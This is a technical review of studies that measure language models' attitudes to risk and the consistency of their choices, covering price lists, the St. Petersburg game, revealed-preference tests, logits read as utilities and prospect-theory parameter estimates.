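| Model | $10 | $10 million |
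|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | −8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5% | −15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5% | −15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −10% | −24% |

Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The four larger ones departed from expected value even though it was in the prompt, so the calculation hypothesis can't fully explain how they choose. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol with $10 gambles also wouldn't show how it would choose when millions of dollars were at stake.

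The smaller models' risk neutrality may not hold across prompts. In the gambles without a scenario, Qwen3-8B chose even the smallest sure amount on the list over a 50-50 chance of nothing or twice the expected value. The prompts differed in several ways, but one possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B follows the expected value when the prompt states it and is otherwise extremely cautious.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, citing Holt and Laury. Yet Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious at higher stakes only when the money was real. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes the same contrast but leaves open whether a model experiences such a task as hypothetical or real. The comparison with people also covers only part of the range of stakes, because Holt and Laury's largest prize was $346.50. Mikaelson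 and colleagues also suggest that safety training makes models more careful as the consequences grow.

Growing caution of this kind need not be inconsistent. Suppose someone owns $100,000 and has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. For her, an even chance of $5 or $15 is worth almost exactly $10. But an even chance of $5 million or $15 million is worth

√(5.1 × 15.1) − 0.1 ≈ 8.68 million,

which is a premium of −13%. One utility function therefore produces neutrality at the bottom of the range and a premium like those of Gemini and Opus 5 at the top. As Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, none of their experiments separates a dislike of risk from the declining value of extra money.

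### Whose Tokens, and what they buy

Mikaelson and colleagues also asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a human and for another AI system. In the last two cases, the model had to estimate what the human or the other system would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents for the 20-Token gamble.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
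| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models were reliably more cautious for a human than for themselves. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of the expected value on a human's behalf. Because the prompt asked for an estimate of the human's preferences, this caution may reflect a prediction about people rather than the model's own attitude to risk. The prediction would be reasonable, since the typical student in the 1992 experiment would have valued the gamble at about 7.5 Tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers for everyone, so its user would get risk-neutral decisions unless she said more about her preferences.

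In the next stage, the prompt linked the Tokens to something of value. For an AI system, more Tokens meant either more GPU cores to run on or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a human, each Token was worth $10. Nobody received any of these things, and the researchers did not try to convince the models that anyone would.

These links usually made models more cautious. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51 Tokens when Tokens bought GPU cores and by 1.06 when they bought steering. Money for a human made no reliable difference to Opus 5, which was already cautious on a human's behalf. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, didn't respond to cores or steering but became 0.67 Tokens more cautious about a human's money. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't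 respond to any of the links.

Steering had a larger effect than GPU cores in all six cases where the two reliably differed. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because steering changes the model's behaviour directly, while cores are only a resource. The prompts did not say how many cores or how much steering a Token would buy. A model might reasonably assume that the first few units matter most. Its preference for the sure amount would then again reflect the value of the good rather than a dislike of risk.

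### Bids for the St. Petersburg game

Almost all of this evidence comes from gambles with even odds. People overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, and a test at 50% can't show whether models do the same. Such a test also leaves out rare, extreme outcomes, which Mikaelson and colleagues consider especially important for safety. The St. Petersburg game is at the other extreme, since its infinite expected value comes entirely from ever larger prizes with ever smaller chances.

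Huang and colleagues collected bids from 28 models, and these resembled human bids. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the models gave finite bids, and the median across all 28 was $10. At temperature 0, 25 gave finite bids, and the median was $20. The researchers then changed the rules to see whether the bids still made sense.

In one version, the game stops after 20 tosses. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with each toss while the chance of winning it halves, so each toss adds $1 to the expected value. If no head appears, which has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, the player wins $2²⁰. This adds another $1, bringing the expected value to $21.

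Most models bid exactly $21 for the shortened game. Huang and colleagues report that 26 of the 28 bid either $21 or an infinite amount at temperature 0.7, and 25 did at temperature 0. But the shortened game can't be worth more than the original, because both pay the same if a head appears within 20 tosses and the original pays more if it doesn't. At temperature 0.7, at least 14 models bid $10 or less for the original, so at least 12 of the 28 must have offered more for the worse game, which no attitude to risk can justify.

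The calculation hypothesis offers a natural explanation. Models bid the expected value when it is a usable number. When it is infinite, they need another way to choose a price, and many settle on a small round sum. Even when Huang and colleagues asked the models to work out the original game's infinite expected value before bidding, 23 of the 28 still gave finite bids. However, the researchers had excluded models that could not calculate the game's expected value, so their sample favours models that can use it.

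Another version gave the player $10,000 for 100 rounds at a fixed price, so she could pay at most $100 a round. About half of the models bid the full $100. A player who bid this much would have less than a 2% chance of coming out ahead, because she would almost certainly need a prize of at least $8,192 in one round. Someone maximizing expected value would still make the bid, since the rare wins are large enough to outweigh all the losses.

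The models also responded poorly to differences in wealth. Under Bernoulli's theory, a richer player should pay somewhat more, but far less than everything she has. Huang and colleagues told the models that they had either $100 or $10,000. Only 5 of the 28 raised their bids while keeping them well below the total. Another 13 bid everything they had or gave some other extreme answer, and the rest changed their bids very little or inconsistently. When the prompt gave the player an occupation instead, only 4 models at temperature 0 and 6 at temperature 0.7 raised their bids at each step from sorter of farm produce to nurse to computer systems manager.

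Asking the models to imagine being human helped a little, raising the number of human-like response patterns at temperature 0 from 13 to 27 out of 112 across the four altered versions of the game. Huang and colleagues took their definition of human-like from earlier research and did not give people the same prompts, so these counts are only a rough guide to how closely the models resemble people. The higher bids for the shortened game are a more serious problem because they would be a mistake for any player who prefers more money to less.

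## Tests of whether one utility function fits all the choices

In Huang and colleagues' study, some models made a plausible bid for each version of the St. Petersburg game, but their bids were inconsistent with one another. Economists look for such contradictions with revealed-preference tests, which check whether a single utility function could have produced many choices by the same chooser. The function can be risk-averse or risk-seeking, so the tests do not favour any attitude to risk.

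### GARP and the efficiency index

In the usual experiment, the chooser divides a budget between two goods at stated prices, then does so again at other prices. Suppose she has 100 to spend each time and makes these choices:

| Price of A | Price of B | She buys | Cost | Cost of her other bundle at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 A and 40 B | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 A and 20 B | 100 | 80 |

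Suppose a shopper who wants more of both goods, A and B, has 100 to spend each time. When B is expensive, she buys the bundle with more B, although the bundle with more A costs only 80. She must therefore prefer the bundle with more B. When A is expensive, she buys the bundle with more A, although the bundle with more B now costs only 80. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both choices.

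GARP extends this reasoning to any number of choices. A chooser reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y if she buys x when she could afford y, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. GARP requires that

if she reveals a preference for x over y, then p·x ≥ p·y at the prices p at which she bought y.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a buyer's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she prefers x to y, she never buys y when x costs less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function fits them all. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a model passes, no further test of the same choices can therefore show that it fails to maximize utility.

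People rarely pass perfectly, so economists usually report Afriat's efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. A purchase of x counts as evidence that the chooser prefers x to y only if y cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget both times, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the chooser wastes up to 20% of her money. A trader could collect it by buying each bundle at the prices where it costs 80 and selling it to her for 100 at the prices where she chooses it. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget.

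GARP is also much weaker than expected utility theory. Suppose A and B are assets, and a coin toss decides which of them pays $1 a unit. The two bundles in the table are then the same gamble, an even chance of $20 or $40, and the chooser paid 100 for a gamble she could have bought for 80. Either purchase alone violates expected utility theory, but it takes both to violate GARP, which doesn't take the odds into account. Dembo and colleagues extended the efficiency index to stricter theories to measure this difference. Of their 154 subjects, 20 satisfied GARP perfectly, but none perfectly fitted expected utility with equal odds for the three assets.

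### GPT-3.5 and 25 budgets

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to give a language model this kind of test. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. In each of 25 rounds, it divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied from round to round. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times at temperature 0 and recruited 347 people in the United States for comparison.

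They also changed the format in two ways. In one, they restated the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". In the other, the model had to pick one of 11 ready-made divisions of the budget. The table gives the average efficiency index. The column for people refers to the original format.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
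| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for itself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP perfectly in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the goods, and was more consistent than people. Raising the temperature made no difference, and neither did telling the model to be a particular kind of decision maker, such as an elderly or a college-educated one. Restating the prices made the model less consistent, even though every budget stayed the same. With risky assets, the correlation between the relative price of a good and the relative amount the model bought weakened from −0.98 to −0.05, so the model almost stopped responding to prices. People's consistency also fell in the new formats, but not by as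 much.

Larger models seem not to have this weakness. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tasks with risky assets and with money for a stranger. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had consistency scores of at least 0.994 in both. Offering 21 fixed options or putting all 25 rounds in a single prompt did not make either model less consistent, but both changes lowered the scores of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Giving the models an occupation had no effect on any of the four. According to Andrews, however, a 2025 study by Wen found that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' choices considerably less consistent, so the effect of assigning roles remains unclear.

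### Rules that pass without weighing anything

A high score means little if the budgets make it impossible to violate GARP. For example, two choices cannot violate GARP if one budget is bigger than the other at every mix of the goods. Researchers therefore simulate choosers who divide each budget at random. In Chen and colleagues' design, 99.9% of these random choosers violated GARP. In the experiment behind *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 random choosers had an average index of only 0.60.

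Using two goods makes the test easier, because any violation then shows up as a contradiction between two choices. With three or more goods, a chooser can pass every comparison of two choices and still have preferences that form a cycle across three, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Andrews therefore suggests richer tests, which need few resources to run on a model.

A model without preferences might follow a fixed rule instead of choosing at random. Someone who always spends half the budget on each good satisfies GARP perfectly, whatever the goods are, and so does someone who always spends everything on the first good. If the goods are assets with equal odds and the first costs twice as much, spending everything on the first buys half the prize with the same chance of winning, but the efficiency index is still 1. Chen and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 bought less of a good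 as its relative price rose, but the half-and-half rule also passes that check.

Their estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 may have followed a rule of this sort. They fitted utility functions that rank bundles by

α × x₁^ρ + (1 − α) × x₂^ρ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods (for the assets, the larger and the smaller payoff), α is the weight on x₁, and ρ determines how fast extra units lose value. People's estimates varied with the goods, from 0.51 to 0.74 for α and from 0.33 to 0.98 for ρ. GPT-3.5's were nearly the same for everything, with α between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52. It treated a stranger's money like its own and tomatoes like meat. A value of 0.5 for both is what results from dividing the points in proportion to what a point buys. If a point buys three units of A or one unit of B, this rule puts 75 points on A and 25 on B. Other patterns of choice could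 produce the same averages, but nothing in the estimates requires the model to have considered what the goods were.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 defaulted to splitting evenly when prices were restated, and to choosing the first or last option when it was given a list. Neither habit would have lowered its score on the index if the model had followed it every time, so the lower score means that the model applied its habits erratically.

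*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* shows that even an animal with a tiny nervous system can do well on such a test, and it stresses that satisfying GARP neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning. Consistency also carries over poorly between settings. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), 1,055 supermarket customers divided budgets between two risky assets, and the consistency of these choices was uncorrelated with the consistency of their own food shopping over two years. A model's score with one kind of budget is therefore weak evidence about its other decisions.

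### Token scores as utilities

Tests of this kind work from finished choices. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also read the numbers that produce the choice. Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster did this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. With u_i for the logit of token i and τ for the temperature, the probability of token i is

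P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Economists know this formula from the random utility model that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to analyse people's choices. In that model, each option has a utility of

U_i = u_i + τ × ε_i,

where ε_i is a random shock from a particular bell-like distribution, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that the two descriptions give identical probabilities. For two options A and B, the log-odds are simply the gap between the logits divided by the temperature:

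log [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) / τ.

Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so an answer with a 60% share at temperature 1 has a 69% share at temperature 0.5.

Economists have to estimate a person's u from many choices, but they can read an open model's u from a single run. The equivalence holds for every prompt, even a question about the capital of France, so it does not show that a model has preferences. The logits within one prompt also cannot form a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked. The test is whether one utility function fits the logits from different prompts.

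### Six diagnostics and twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested this in June 2026 with seven open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba and five proprietary ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt asked the model to choose between investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The model had to reply with a single letter. For most tests of the proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers. The table gives the lowest and highest scores, where 1 is ideal.

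| Diagnostic | What it checks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
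| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Some of these tests measure less than their names suggest. The completeness test only checks whether a model followed the answer format. The last diagnostic does not test the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles. The monotonicity test partly measures attitude to risk, since a risk-seeking investor could reasonably accept a lower return for more variation. Still, the models ranked portfolios largely consistently, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.95 for transitivity.

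The strength of their preferences was far less stable. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score for irrelevant alternatives, 0.122, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. If a model favours A over B by 90 to 1, a shift of that size toward B reduces the odds to 6 to 1, so its usual answer is still A. If it favours A by only 3 to 1, the same shift makes it favour B by 5 to 1.

Position had a similar effect. Buchanan and Foster showed the seven open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that were about equally good according to the model's own fitted utility function. Position therefore matters most in close decisions, which are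 also the most informative about attitudes to risk. When estimating risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster used both orders of each pair or allowed for an average advantage of the first option.

### How risk-averse the models were

To measure attitudes to risk, they assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is worth

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²).

Every model had a positive β, which means risk aversion, with values from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. For Qwen3 8B, the formula gives the safer portfolio a value of 4.6 and the riskier one 6.9, so the model would choose the riskier one. For Ministral 3 8B, the values are 3.6 and −1.4, so it would choose the safer one, and users of the two models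 would end up with different investments.

These differences depend heavily on wording, however. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios in a more compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. That of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk-neutral. The gap between two wordings can thus exceed the gap between the most and least cautious models, and "innate" is a strong word for a quantity that moves this much. (Fine-tuning can move it too.)

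The setting may also encourage caution. The prompt asks for an "annual financial portfolio", and writing about investment usually treats variation in returns as undesirable. A model that answers like a financial adviser will look risk-averse here even if it is neutral about a gamble for Tokens, as Qwen3 8B was in Mikaelson and colleagues' price list. The formula is also only an approximation. With Ministral's β, it wrongly implies that an investor would prefer a 44% return to a 60% return.

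### What a single token leaves out

Because the model must answer in one token, it cannot calculate or weigh anything in writing first. Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to people's fast, intuitive judgements, and describe the result as the preference a model has before it reasons about a decision. The restriction makes the measurement exact, since the logits at that point completely determine the choice. It also limits how far the result applies to AI agents, which now typically reason at length before they act. In tests with price lists, some models moved closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned.

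In a smaller experiment, Buchanan and Foster let four of the open models explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives β and the position effect, in logits. A positive effect favours the first option.

| Model | β, one token | β, after reasoning | Position effect, one token | Position effect, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
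| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

All four models remained risk-averse, but two became less so and two more so. Reasoning strengthened the effect of position in every case. These are small models that their developers did not build mainly for reasoning, so the result may not hold for larger ones. By contrast, Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, but far fewer in models that spent extra tokens on reasoning.

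### Preferences about anything at all

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether one utility function could cover much more than money. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and showed each pair in both orders. They then assumed that the worth of each outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

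P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for someone who answered by tossing a coin. But many of the comparisons are easy (almost any chooser would rank an asteroid strike below a kayak), and easy comparisons rarely lead to cycles.

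Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility directly. They included gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing among the options, and fitted a utility to each gamble as if it were an ordinary outcome. If a model follows the theory, that utility should equal the gamble's expected utility, calculated from the utilities fitted to its possible results. The typical gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, whether or not the prompt gave probabilities. In one example without stated probabilities, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

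Checking whether two measures of the distance between utilities agree is a more demanding test than counting cycles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method infers the distance from choices between gambles. The other measure infers it from how consistently the model chooses between two outcomes, which are far apart if the model almost always chooses the same one. The two measures roughly agreed in capable models, but a small average error can hide systematic violations, such as a common-ratio effect that appears in only a few of the gambles.

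Another dispute concerns choices that depend on the order of the options. GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car. It always took the money when offered $10,000 and always took the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by picking the first option. They show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices. Buchanan and Foster's result fits this reading, since position mattered most between portfolios of nearly equal value.

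But a chooser who prefers more money to less can be indifferent between the car and only one sum. If GPT-4o also picked the first option when the sum was $3,500, indifference could not explain both answers. The model might have a bias towards the first option that outweighs small differences in value, or no settled preference between the car and sums in that range. Forcing a choice hides the second possibility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires a preference between every pair of options. Raising the sum in small steps would show how wide the range is.

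Andrews emphasizes that coherent preferences need not be good ones. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Their evidence consists mostly of statements about imaginary outcomes, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the one they chose, such as answering one of two questions or sorting a shorter or longer list. They again found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models, after correcting for position biases that were large in several models. They mention a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence. They also report that Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as incentives to improve their work and found no reliable effect.

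## Estimating prospect theory's parameters from model choices

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate utility to each of 500 outcomes. Prospect theory describes a chooser with only three numbers: the value function's exponent, the loss-aversion factor λ and the weighting parameter γ. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, the median exponent was 0.88, the median λ was 2.25 and the median γ for gains was 0.61. All three are 1 for someone who chooses by expected value. Researchers have estimated these numbers for language models in order to compare the models with one another and with people.

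### From choices to parameters

A researcher first collects many choices between gambles and sure amounts. She then assumes that the model gives each option a value V, as prospect theory describes, and adds a rule for random error, such as

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × (V_gamble − V_sure))).

This is McFadden's random utility formula again, with μ in place of 1/τ. The larger μ is, the more closely the choices follow the values. A computer searches for the parameters that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices given those parameters.

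Suppose a model can accept or refuse two bets, and answers each ten times. It accepts an even chance of winning £6 or losing £4 five times, and an even chance of winning £10 or losing £4 nine times. To keep the case small, set the exponent to 1 and leave the probabilities undistorted. The bets are then worth 3 − 2λ and 5 − 2λ, and refusing is worth zero. With λ = 1.5 and μ = 1.1, the values are 0 and 2, and the rule predicts acceptance rates of 50% and 90%. The likelihood of the twenty answers is

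0.5¹⁰ × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.000038.

No other parameters fit better, because the predictions already match the observed shares. Expected value is the special case in which λ is 1. With λ fixed at 1, the best μ is about 0.59, which predicts rates of 64% and 85% and lowers the likelihood to 0.000022.

A formula with an extra parameter can never fit worse, so researchers charge it for the parameter. A common measure is the Bayesian information criterion,

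BIC = −2 × ln(likelihood) + k × ln(n),

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and lower is better. Expected value scores 24.4 here and the formula with loss aversion 26.4, so twenty answers do not justify the extra parameter. If the model accepted the same shares in 200 answers, the scores would be 219.4 and 214.2, and loss aversion would win. Answers from a language model are cheap to collect, so even a slight departure from expected value, whatever its cause, will eventually favour the more complicated formula.

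### Early estimates

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, estimated the parameters from price lists without using a likelihood. They gave each of three models a set of three lists 300 times and asked for the row at which the model would switch. Each switching row limits the parameters to a range, and they used the midpoint as the estimate. They then repeated the lists with personas, which are short descriptions of a person's age, sex, education and other traits. The table converts their risk-aversion measure into the exponent used above.

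| Chooser | Exponent | Exponent with personas | λ | λ with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.66 | 6.32 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.72 |
| People | 0.52 | | 3.47 | |

Jia and colleagues concluded that the three models were generally risk-averse and loss-averse, as people are. But GPT-4 Turbo had the most sharply curved value function of the three without a persona and the least curved when given one. The persona prompt told the model to consider how the person described would decide, so the answers given with a persona may be predictions about people.

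The lists also give only rough estimates. A chooser who simply switches halfway through both lists of gains, after row 7 of 14, would have an estimated exponent of 0.6 and a weighting parameter of 0.7, close to the human averages of 0.52 and 0.69. The list with losses has only seven rows, so for a chooser with Claude's exponent, switching after the sixth row is compatible with any λ from about 4.8 to 13.5.

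*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) instead estimated certainty equivalents for 56 gambles and fitted the 1992 equations to them. To pass its consistency check, a model had to switch only once between accepting and rejecting the sure amounts in at least 80% of its answers. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. For gains, neither distorted probabilities, and both were less risk-averse than people. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people do, and distorted probabilities more than they do, while GPT-4 avoided risk. Ross and colleagues concluded that the models' economic behaviour was neither fully human nor fully rational.

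The paper's sample prompt states the gamble's expected value, which may explain some of the near-rational results. The equations explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's certainty equivalents and 92% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but such figures are easy to reach when gambles differ greatly in size. For example, if gambles were spread evenly around zero and a chooser's certainty equivalent were always 80% of the expected value, using the expected value as the prediction would overshoot by a quarter every time and still explain 94% of the variation.

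### Small gambles with recent models

Marks and Vollberg compared how well several formulas fit the choices described earlier, which had even odds and stakes of up to £12. Each of their nine models made 90 choices in each of 30 runs. Prospect theory had the best BIC for eight of the nine. The table gives λ and the exponent for gains, both estimated from gambles that mix a gain with a loss. It also gives the share of all choices that a fit to the full set predicted correctly.

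| Model | Exponent | λ | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 94% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 1.03 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.44 | 1.59 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.39 | 1.05 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | 1.04 | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 1.03 | 73% |

Loss aversion was weak or absent in nearly all of the models. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest estimate of loss aversion, but prospect theory fitted its choices so badly that predicting its overall rate of gambling for every choice would have worked better.

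In one of the comparisons, when GPT-5 nano saw all the gambles in a single prompt, expected value scored better than prospect theory (523.8 with one parameter against 532.5 with three, where lower is better). Prospect theory's extra parameters improved the fit too little to offset the penalty for adding them.

### Why a good fit may mean little

Only gambles that mix gains and losses can separate loss aversion (λ) from choice consistency (μ). In a gamble with only gains, λ does not appear. In a choice between two losses, λ multiplies the value of both options, so doubling it has exactly the same effect as doubling μ, and a model with strong loss aversion looks identical to one that chooses very consistently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of reasoning and conversational models, avoids the problem by replacing λ and μ with one consistency parameter for gains and another for losses.

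Different combinations of curvature and probability weighting can also predict the same choices. With an exponent of 0.88 and the 1992 weight of 0.42 for an even chance, a 50% chance of £10 is worth roughly £3.70. An exponent of 0.70 with no probability weighting gives roughly the same value, and the match holds for a prize of any size. Marks and Vollberg used only even odds, so their formulas leave weighting out, and any effect it has is included in the estimated exponent.

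Mixed bets have a similar ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash's estimates, a λ of 1.04 and an exponent of 0.34, imply that it should accept a bet if the gain is at least 14% larger than the loss. A λ of 1.14 and an exponent of 1 imply the same threshold. The same option has the higher value under both pairs in every such bet, so we can distinguish the pairs only by the pattern of errors. Comparing two models' λ without considering their exponents can therefore be misleading.

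Prospect theory can also fit a model's choices better than expected value does when the model is just calculating expected value. Marks and Vollberg ran their stock-trading task in three formats with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. In three of the six cases, the model accepted every bet with a positive expected value and refused all the others, including 184 ties in which the gain equalled the loss. Expected value had a BIC of 262.7 and prospect theory 43.6 (lower is better). The ties account for this gap, because the expected-value formula gives each one a 50% chance of being accepted, which adds 2 × 184 × ln 2 ≈ 255 to its BIC. Prospect theory accounts for the refusals with a λ of 1.11.

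That figure does not measure loss aversion, because with an exponent of 1, any λ between 1 and about 1.11 would predict the same choices. Whenever the gain exceeded the loss, it was larger by at least about 11%. The 95% interval of 1.101 to 1.115 still looks precise. Marks and Vollberg do not interpret λ when a formula predicts at least 98% of a model's choices, since those choices include too few close decisions to determine its value.

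### Replacing the numbers with words

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parameters stay the same when the prompt expresses the odds differently. They used 35 pairs of gambles much like those in Jia and colleagues' lists, but presented them one at a time in random order so that a model could not simply switch from one option to the other partway down a list. Seven models answered each pair 256 times. The researchers told the five open models not to reason. They let GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason, but told them not to calculate expected values. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about how these models choose when free to calculate.

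With numerical odds, five of the seven models met the study's two standards for a reliable fit: an average error of at most 20 percentage points in the predicted shares, and a modest improvement over coin-tossing. Two of those five still had implausible parameters. Qwen2.5 7B had a λ of 0.01, which gives losses almost no weight, and GPT-5 mini had a λ of 4.00. Both values appear to be limits of the range the computer searched.

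The researchers next measured the probability each model treated as equivalent to each of 14 expressions. For example, they offered a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and a "likely" win of $100, and varied the stated chance until the model chose each option half the time. "Likely" was equivalent to 65% for Qwen2.5 32B, 50% for GPT-5 mini and 5% for Qwen2.5 7B. They then replaced the odds with pairs of expressions and re-estimated the parameters for the five open models. The table compares the original estimates with those for words in both options.

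| Model | Exponent, numbers → words | λ, numbers → words | γ, numbers → words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.75 → 1.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.57 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 → 0.34 | 0.01 → 4.00 | 3.65 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 → 0.59 | 1.91 → 2.53 | 0.90 → 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 → 0.61 | 1.21 → 1.82 | 0.87 → 0.66 |

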